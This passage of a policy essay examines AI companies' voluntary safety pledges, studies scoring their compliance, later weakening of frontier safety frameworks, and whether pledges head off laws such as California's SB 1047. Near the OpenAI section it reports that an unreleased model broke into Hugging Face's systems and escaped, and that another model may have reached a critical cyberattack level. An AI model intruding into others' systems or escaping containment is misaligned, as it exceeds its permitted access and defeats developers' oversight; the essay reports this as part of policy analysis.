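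The argument is much more convincing as a case for having a confidential channel alongside a regulator than for having one instead of a regulator. Meserole's advice to Congress to avoid entirely new channels leans at least slightly toward the latter. Trust also works best where the companies want the same thing, and all six want to stop jailbreaks and unauthorised copying. They have less interest in delaying their own profitable releases or publicising their own mistakes, and on those matters a confidential forum of peers gives safety advocates no leverage.

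The defence would be stronger if outsiders could check it. The Forum could publish how many vulnerabilities its members shared in a year, how many members contributed and how long the recipients took to fix the flaws. These totals would give an attacker almost no useful information, and outsiders could see from them whether the agreement had changed what the companies do.

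## What did AI companies promise in 2023 and 2024, and did they keep their word?

A pledge has no staff, budget or board, but it can still favour incumbents if its rules suit them. The White House brokered the AI companies' first pledge in July 2023 but had no power to impose it, so field theory's exception for governance units that the state imposes doesn't really apply.

Apple stayed out for a year, apparently without penalty, and signed only in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor what the signatories did. Officials had some leverage because they could push for new laws, and in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called the pledge "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The prospect of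 new laws gave companies a reason to sign, but less reason to keep their commitments afterwards. The exception also assumes a neutral arbiter, and nobody had that role here.

### Eight promises and their small print

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple later brought the total to 16. All made essentially the same eight promises. The first was red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. The third was about protecting a model's weights, its trained parameters, from theft.

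| Commitment | What each company promised | Only for models beyond the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test new models for dangers such as help with weapons, self-replication and bias | Yes |
| Information sharing | Work towards exchanging warnings with governments and other companies, and establish or join a forum for shared standards | No |
| Weight security | Protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff | Yes |
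| Outside reports of flaws | Reward people who find and report weaknesses | Yes |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made sound and images | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and empower safety teams | No |
| Public benefit | Support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | No |

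As the last column shows, five of the eight promises covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out three days later that the companies had promised nothing about a new model that was only as capable as GPT-4. OpenAI had also promised nothing about the security of GPT-4's weights.

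There was a case for this limit. CNAS considered models beyond the frontier an important category to regulate, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called the announcement's explicit focus on them notable. But the word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promises cover every leading model released since, but if the frontier moves as models improve, they never cover a company that stays slightly behind its rivals.

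When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. If the industry's best model scored 90 on some test and a company's best scored 60, the September wording would cover a new model from that company that scored 75, but the July wording would not. Most of the new signatories were not at the frontier, so they would have had to do very little under the original wording.

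The promise to establish or join a forum was easy to keep. Four of the seven signatories announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after signing. That was hardly enough time to plan and negotiate it, so the work had presumably begun before they signed. The White House talks may have prompted the idea, but by the time the companies signed, the promise probably changed nothing.

The companies set no end date for the commitments, which they said they intended to keep "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". When the Trump administration took office in 2025, it rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments. The companies were still bound by the commitments' own terms, but no office had been monitoring them, so the new administration could ignore them without having to close anything down.

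### How much could the companies show?

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough check of the White House promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and scored all 16 companies on each. To meet the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to publicly identify such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

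Two researchers independently assigned each of the 480 scores and recorded a source and a quotation for it. They agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported what its models could do, which is unsurprising because companies also advertise their models this way. No company met the standard for helping citizens to understand AI.

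The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average score of 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. In their detailed scores, however, Palantir gets full marks, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23 per cent, still the lowest for any commitment. Apart from Palantir, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so it made little sense to ask them for this promise.

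The highest average score, 92 per cent for marking AI content, is partly due to companies that made no sound or image models receiving full points. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and it scored 77 per cent on the other 26 indicators, which is still high.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with an excellent but undisclosed programme for detecting disloyal staff scores the same as a company with no programme. Only the commitment on public reporting clearly obliged companies to publish what they had done. Companies may therefore have protected their weights well despite the score of 17 per cent for weight security, since publishing details of their defences would help attackers.

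Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a company that makes a public promise should be willing to show that it has kept it. They also point out that at least one company met each of the weight-security indicators, so it must be possible to disclose something without helping thieves. That seems right, since a company can state that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without explaining how to evade it.

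The method could also overstate a company's compliance, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The figure of 53 per cent therefore measures how much the companies could demonstrate from their own documents, and their actual compliance could be higher or lower.

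Companies also made claims that the researchers rejected. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. No official was responsible for ruling on such claims, so each company could declare itself compliant.

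The study cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledge, because it has no comparison group and no scores from before the signing. In their automated search, the researchers asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn a point for a practice it had adopted before signing. Wang and colleagues rightly recommend that future signatories report whether they changed their conduct because of a commitment.

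Frontier Model Forum members scored an average of 74 per cent, against 41 for the other signatories. The Forum does not deserve credit for most of this gap, because a company needs a safety record to join, so members were likely to score well anyway. Membership directly helped with two of the 30 indicators, on sharing information, but this accounts for at most seven of the 33 percentage points.

Early signatories also scored higher, but this is nearly the same finding, because the first seven companies to sign were the six that now belong to the Forum plus Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group did better because its business practices fitted the commitments better. Field theory would predict this, since incumbents tend to do well under rules that describe what they already do. But the leading companies may instead have tried harder, and we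 can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The responsible department said the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

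### What the Seoul signatories owed

The British and South Korean governments announced those agreements, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024. Nine of the 16 signatories had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu AI, and Abu Dhabi's G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

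The Seoul commitments were stricter than the White House ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so anyone could check whether it had done so. The definition of frontier AI also included models that only matched the most advanced ones, which closed the gap that CNAS had noticed.

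Each company promised to do the following:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold
- say how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks.

If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the most demanding promise in either pledge, because a company that kept it might have to abandon a product worth billions of dollars.

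The signatories also reaffirmed a list of good practices that closely follows the eight White House commitments. Ten of the 16 White House signatories, counting Nvidia, have therefore made much the same promises twice. They made the second set through two foreign governments, so a change of US president did not affect it.

### How many published a framework?

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices but had no framework covering severe risks,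 and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

Ten of the original 16 delivered, including every member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) still had no framework 16 months after the deadline. They seem to have faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity, and they even received a little credit in the index for having signed.

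The companies promised more than to publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds based on a model's capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had none of the three. A missing capability threshold does not prove a breach, because the Seoul text also allowed other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk. A framework with no conditions for stopping is harder to excuse, because the companies had promised to stop in the extreme case.

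Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI applied a much stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, and it would be unfair to expect a young industry to match one with decades of accidents to learn from. The researchers therefore also calculated what a company would score if it combined the best practices from across the 12 frameworks. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies had evidently left out promises that at least one competitor thought it could make.

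The Seoul signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. Yet Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Without such a definition, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

They also found that some companies judged risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. A Meta model that could help someone carry out a particular attack might therefore not cross the threshold if a rival had already released a model with the same ability, even though there would then be two such models.

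The quality of a company's framework also doesn't show how carefully the company acts. A company may ignore a strong framework, or have careful internal procedures despite a weak one. In a Future of Life Institute survey, Anthropic and Meta reported that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. The institute listed OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still implementing theirs more than a year after the deadline.

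### Who decides what a promise means?

A company can weaken a promise by interpreting its wording narrowly. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, until April. Critics accused Google of breaking its promises on public reporting. Google replied that the March version was an experimental release and that it intended to publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

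In 2023 Google promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to fall under that promise despite the label "experimental", because members of the public were using it and it was far more capable than GPT-4. But the promise set no deadline, and Google did publish a report within weeks. The delay still mattered, because people were using the model during those weeks without the information that was supposed to help them judge it. An arbiter could have settled the question quickly, but there was none, so Google's reading of its own promise prevailed.

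### Can a company rewrite its own promise?

In the Seoul commitments, the signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish their reasons when this happened. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. A company can therefore argue that it may revise even that promise as long as it explains why.

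Some companies did not provide the explanation. Stelling and colleagues tracked xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It had also committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but later said only that it "may" do so.

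Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It replaced the number and dates with a reference to "historical rates", and the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk the model added compared with competitors' models.

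Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they caution that a company can simplify a public document while keeping or even improving its internal procedures. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their reasons so that outsiders would not have to guess. xAI and Google DeepMind seem to have fallen short of this fairly undemanding promise.

### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

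Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions so far. Most revisions were minor, but Anthropic had committed to pausing even if its competitors carried on, and version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026.

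The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of its expert reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change, but gave the company's framework the highest grade of the nine it assessed.

Anthropic did explain itself at length, and Stelling and colleagues use it as an example of how to revise a framework openly. Part of its reasoning had appeared in an earlier version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same threshold, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

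In return, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under the new version, explaining how it decided whether to continue development. Safety advocates can use these reports to question its decisions. But the reports are a weaker protection than a promise to stop, because a company can describe a danger thoroughly and still continue.

### OpenAI reaches its own red line

In its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the framework's April 2025 revision, the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it when the law didn't require it to.

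OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the critical level if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm of a kind with no real precedent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that point until it had specified safeguards that met a critical standard.

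In July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have passed this point. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. On 18 August, OpenAI said that a different model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also changing several safety practices and rewriting the framework.

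OpenAI said in its defence that it had written most of the old framework in December 2023 and that the document was obsolete for systems that could hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said OpenAI had "put in place requirements and expectations for safe development". The company had also paused some of its most advanced training.

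The pause counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do, at some disadvantage to itself, which is the kind of conduct the framework was supposed to produce. But the escape at Hugging Face would have put pressure on OpenAI to pause anyway, so we can't tell how much the written promise contributed.

The promise was also weak because it did not define adequate safeguards in advance. OpenAI had agreed to halt until it specified them, so it could decide what was adequate after a model had reached the threshold, when every week of delay was costing it money. Some revision was probably unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could have described in detail how to contain a model like Astra. But OpenAI could have asked someone outside the company to approve the new terms.

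OpenAI now keeps its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets emerging legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This separation puts the promises that exceed the law in the document that the company can change most freely.

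### Is it reasonable to wait for competitors?

The Future of Life Institute closely examined promises to pause unilaterally by four leading American developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. All four had weakened or abandoned these promises, and some had made them depend on what competitors did.

The companies have a serious argument against stopping alone. If one developer stops and its rivals continue, a rival will build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a few months later and with less care. The developer that stopped also loses revenue, staff and influence over what happens next. The Frontier Model Forum, cited by Stelling and colleagues, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

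Yet the companies already had powerful rivals when they made the original promises in 2023 and 2024, and the promises were valuable because they seemed to hold regardless of competition. A promise to stop doesn't constrain a company until one of its models approaches the threshold. If the company adds a condition about competitors just as this starts to happen, safety advocates have reason to wonder whether it ever meant to keep the promise.

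Such conditions also reinforce one another. If Anthropic will pause only when OpenAI does, and OpenAI only when Google does, they can all keep their word without pausing. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would act only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The companies did not define what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when to lift it, and none offered to pause first.

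## Do voluntary pledges head off binding law?

A promise that a company can rewrite may still help it in politics, if it persuades enough people that a law is unnecessary. Economists had a theory of how this works long before there were AI pledges, to explain why polluters sometimes cut emissions when no law required it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. A company can therefore stop a campaign by volunteering less than the law would require, as long as the remaining gain from a law isn't worth the time and money needed to campaign for it.

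### How much does a company have to offer?

Suppose that safety advocates value a strict AI law at 100, have a 50 per cent chance of winning it and must spend 20 on the campaign. With no pledge, they can expect a gain of 50 for a cost of 20, so they campaign. Now a company offers a voluntary standard that is worth v to them. A law would add only 100 − v to what they already have, so they give up the campaign once

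0.5 × (100 − v) ≤ 20

The pledge must therefore be worth at least 60. If the campaign cost only 10, the pledge would have to be worth at least 80, because the advocates would campaign for a smaller gain.

In the usual economic models, an established company keeps a rival out by making entry unprofitable. Maxwell and colleagues point out that here the company deters its opponents by making them better off. A pledge can block a law and raise safety at the same time. In the first example, the advocates give up a 50% chance of 100, which is worth 50 on average, and get 60 for certain.

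This happy result depends on the campaign being cheap, as a few more cases show:

| Cost of the campaign | Average safety gain with no pledge | Smallest pledge that stops the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 80 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 60 | 0, as nobody campaigns | None needed |

When the campaign costs 40, a pledge worth only 20 is enough to stop it, and safety is lower than it would have been on average without the pledge. The advocates are still slightly better off because they save the 40. Members of the public lose because they would have had the law's protection without paying for the campaign.

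The campaign's chance of success matters just as much. If it fell from 50 to 25 per cent while the campaign still cost 20, the company could offer 20 instead of 60. A pledge therefore raises safety only to the extent that the threat of law is credible.

The company must also prefer making the pledge to fighting the strict law. If that law would cost it 100 and has an even chance of passing, fighting costs the company 50 on average, plus what it spends on lobbying. It will make the pledge only if the pledge costs less than that total. This is plausible when the last few precautions the law would require cost far more than the rest, because the pledge can leave them out.

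Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership grew. This supports the claim that companies restrain themselves when the threat of regulation is greater, but it is weaker evidence that their restraint prevented any law.

### Where AI may not fit

The model assumes that advocates know what a pledge is worth. If they think a company has only a 50 per cent chance of keeping a pledge worth 60, they should value it at 30, and a campaign costing 20 is then worth 35 to them. AI companies have revised their promises often enough that people who follow the subject probably discount them in this way. A busy legislator may not, and might drop a bill in return for a pledge that delivers half of what it seems to offer.

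Advocates may also have much more at stake than in a dispute over pollution. Someone who thinks unregulated AI could cause a catastrophe might value a strict law at 1,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the pledge would have to be worth 960 to them to stop the campaign. Companies can hardly satisfy such people with a modest promise, so if pledges head off AI law, they probably do so by satisfying legislators and voters with milder views.

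The example has one campaign for one law, but AI companies face Congress, fifty state legislatures and the European Union, and a promise to the White House may not satisfy a California state senator. To head off a law, the companies also have to act together, because one careful developer does little to reassure a legislator who worries about the whole industry. Yet each developer would rather leave the burdensome promises to its rivals.

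A pledge can even make a law easier to pass, since it gives legislators a text to copy and evidence that the companies consider the measures feasible. If the pledge worth 60 raised the chance of a law from 50 to 60 per cent, a campaign would be worth 24, which is more than it costs, so the advocates would resume campaigning.

Finally, advocates can try again next year. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model a contest that continues over time and find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay may be harder to tolerate in AI than in an industry whose products barely change, because the models that a law was meant to cover may be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

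### Do pledges make people want less law?

A pledge can head off law only if it changes what somebody wants or does. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) uses "preempt" to mean heading off law, not federal law overriding state law. It reports experiments on three groups whose demands can lead to environmental laws: voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, a bird-conservation organisation, helped the researchers reach the activists. The researchers told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how this affected support for stricter government rules.

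Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House pledge came fairly close to this, since its 16 signatories included most of the leading American developers.

A later test casts doubt on the size of the effect. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two randomised studies with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to represent the US population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and asked about laws requiring a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges made no statistically significant difference to support for the laws. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morals and credibility, but did not make the company better at persuading people to favour or oppose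 a law.

For the other study, Kim and colleagues chose the use of neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because opinions on it might shift easily. Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants who read about Walmart's voluntary efforts became about three points *more* supportive of regulation on a 100-point scale. Two beliefs seemed to affect support in opposite ways. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support, but they also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less.

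Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the drop was only marginally significant.

So AI pledges have probably had little effect on voters' support for regulation. But Kim and colleagues tested only the general public, and they acknowledge that their studies offer little evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly or activists who must choose between targeting companies and governments. Malhotra and colleagues' finding about officials therefore still stands, and officials matter more here because few voters follow the details of a bill on frontier models.

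The public's response may also depend on whether people hear from critics. Researchers in NRP 73, a Swiss national research programme, found that substantive efforts by companies can reduce public support for regulation, but this support is unlikely to change when someone accuses the companies of greenwashing. By analogy, advocates who publicise an AI company's broken promises may help maintain public support for binding law, even if the company never changes its conduct.

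### From welcoming regulation to fighting a bill

When the companies signed the White House pledge, they had said publicly that they expected law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had invited "regulatory interventions" by governments in testimony to Congress two months earlier, as Confino reported, and the signatories described their promises as lasting until regulations replaced them. But OpenAI was already qualifying its position. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) discusses a 2023 response to a government request for comment in which OpenAI suggested that government should concentrate on developing the "nascent" methods for evaluating risks and capabilities.

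The first serious test came in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most advanced models to test them before deployment, adopt safety and security protocols and submit to outside audits. The state's attorney general would have enforced it, and developers could have been liable for some harms. The companies had already promised much of the testing, but the audits, liability and state enforcement were new.

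OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. According to Local News Matters, Google claimed that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta claimed that it would deter innovation. Another article from the same outlet, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), reported that Microsoft had also sent lawmakers a lengthy letter. More than 130 startup founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator signed a letter against the bill, so the opposition went well beyond the incumbents.

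Anthropic (2024), by contrast, told the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Legislators adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued that the immaturity of AI evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" (quoted in Yew and Judge). Anthropic thus helped to weaken the bill and then gave it lukewarm support, while its main rivals wanted it to fail.

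The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, says in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that companies were content with oversight that relied on industry expertise, such as the testing agreements OpenAI and Anthropic made with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. It says large parts of the industry then fought even a narrow bill "with all their might". This is a fair description of OpenAI, but not of Anthropic.

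A company can also want regulation and sincerely dislike a particular bill. A reasonable test is whether it supported another binding rule that would have been about as demanding. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) named three federal bills it had endorsed. It said that one gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to research resources, and the third supported AI education. None of these descriptions includes a safety duty for OpenAI.

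### Who cited the pledges, and who did not?

OpenAI's letter mentions the White House commitments twice, as part of a federal effort that the company said was already under way. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should handle national security and that a patchwork of state laws would drive talent and companies out of California. The pledges support this argument, but it does not depend on them.

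OpenAI wrote in the letter that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which it said included a series of voluntary commitments. But companies do not sign executive orders, and the companies had made their commitments in July 2023, before the president issued his order in October. The wording may be careless, but it blurs the difference between a promise and an act of government, and makes the federal effort sound more binding than it was. OpenAI added that the provisions had "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that the pledge had not required it to change much.

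Business groups drew the connection more directly. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition urged legislators to vote no and called for a national approach, which it said was why many of its members had signed the White House pledge. After the bill passed, another industry coalition asked Newsom for a veto in a letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. The coalition cited its members' support for the same commitments and said it would "even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the following year. The industry was pointing to its voluntary commitments and offering something milder later if the strict law was dropped, which is close to the bargain in the economic model.

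Other opponents did not use the pledges as an argument against the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a 7 August letter to Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes instead of existing harms such as discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also objected that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they were liable for what other people did with them. She never suggested that the companies' promises made the bill unnecessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts, by which it may have meant the pledges, the executive order or both.

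Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom’s Veto of California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) called this "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He could have made this criticism of the bill's design even if no company had signed a pledge.

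Yew and Judge suggest that the companies' safety work could also weaken law less directly. They argue that when companies present evaluation as a young science in which they are the experts, regulators come to favour voluntary "if-then" commitments like those in the companies' frameworks. They do not claim that safety techniques are ineffective or that companies are insincere about them. Lofgren's complaint about immature science resembles what OpenAI and Amodei had said. She may have picked it up from the industry, but she may equally have reached it by herself, since evaluation was immature in 2024.

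### The fight over federal pre-emption

In 2025 the companies split again, this time over federal pre-emption, in which US federal law overrides state law. In its March comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI proposed relief from state laws on frontier models for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google's comments also asked for federal pre-emption of those laws. In June, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and called for a federal transparency standard.

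OpenAI's proposal is the clearest example of a company offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for freedom from binding rules, because OpenAI stated the exchange openly. The exchange could serve the public well if the federal partnership involved serious testing, but poorly if companies could leave at any time and states could not get their powers back.

Republicans proposed the ban on state laws in May during budget negotiations, but dropped it after Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (2025). Blackburn wanted Congress to stop states from acting only after it had passed online-safety and privacy laws of its own.

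Much of the continuing pressure on states in 2026 came from the federal government. Trump administration officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. If those bills fail, that pressure is a more obvious cause than any company's pledge.

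### What policy experts saw

Much lobbying happens in private, so researchers have also interviewed people who watch it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews about regulatory capture in January and February 2024. They define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

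The experts worried mostly about weak regulation or none. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in nine.

Experts were concerned that voluntary pledges such as the White House commitments and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were effectively setting the agenda for regulation. One said that companies use such announcements to try to prove to policymakers that they are building the technology thoughtfully. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. On this view, pledges work more by shaping what the law says than by preventing it, which would also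 count as entrenchment in field theory.

But most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. They also note that self-regulation can be beneficial. They counted how many experts mentioned each channel but did not measure how much it changed, and the interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before most of the fight over SB 1047, and some of the experts might have been more worried by September.

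Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are more pessimistic. They searched news coverage of major global AI events for signs of corporate influence and identified 27 patterns of capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list of patterns is useful for recognising a tactic, but judging whether the tactic worked requires knowing what would have happened without it.

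### Which laws would have passed without the pledges?

Nobody can observe the laws that pledges may have prevented, and the absence of a law after a pledge is poor evidence that the pledge stopped it. Lyon (2000), who helped develop the original model, shows in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has already made stronger measures infeasible. The pledge then results from the failure to legislate, but an observer would see a pledge and no law in either case.

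Lyon's account seems to fit Congress better. Congress had failed for years to pass a general data-privacy law, so its failure to pass a strict law on frontier AI needs no special explanation. Suppose that without the pledges it had a 10 per cent chance of passing one by the end of 2025. Even if the pledges removed that chance completely, there is only a 10 per cent chance that they changed the outcome.

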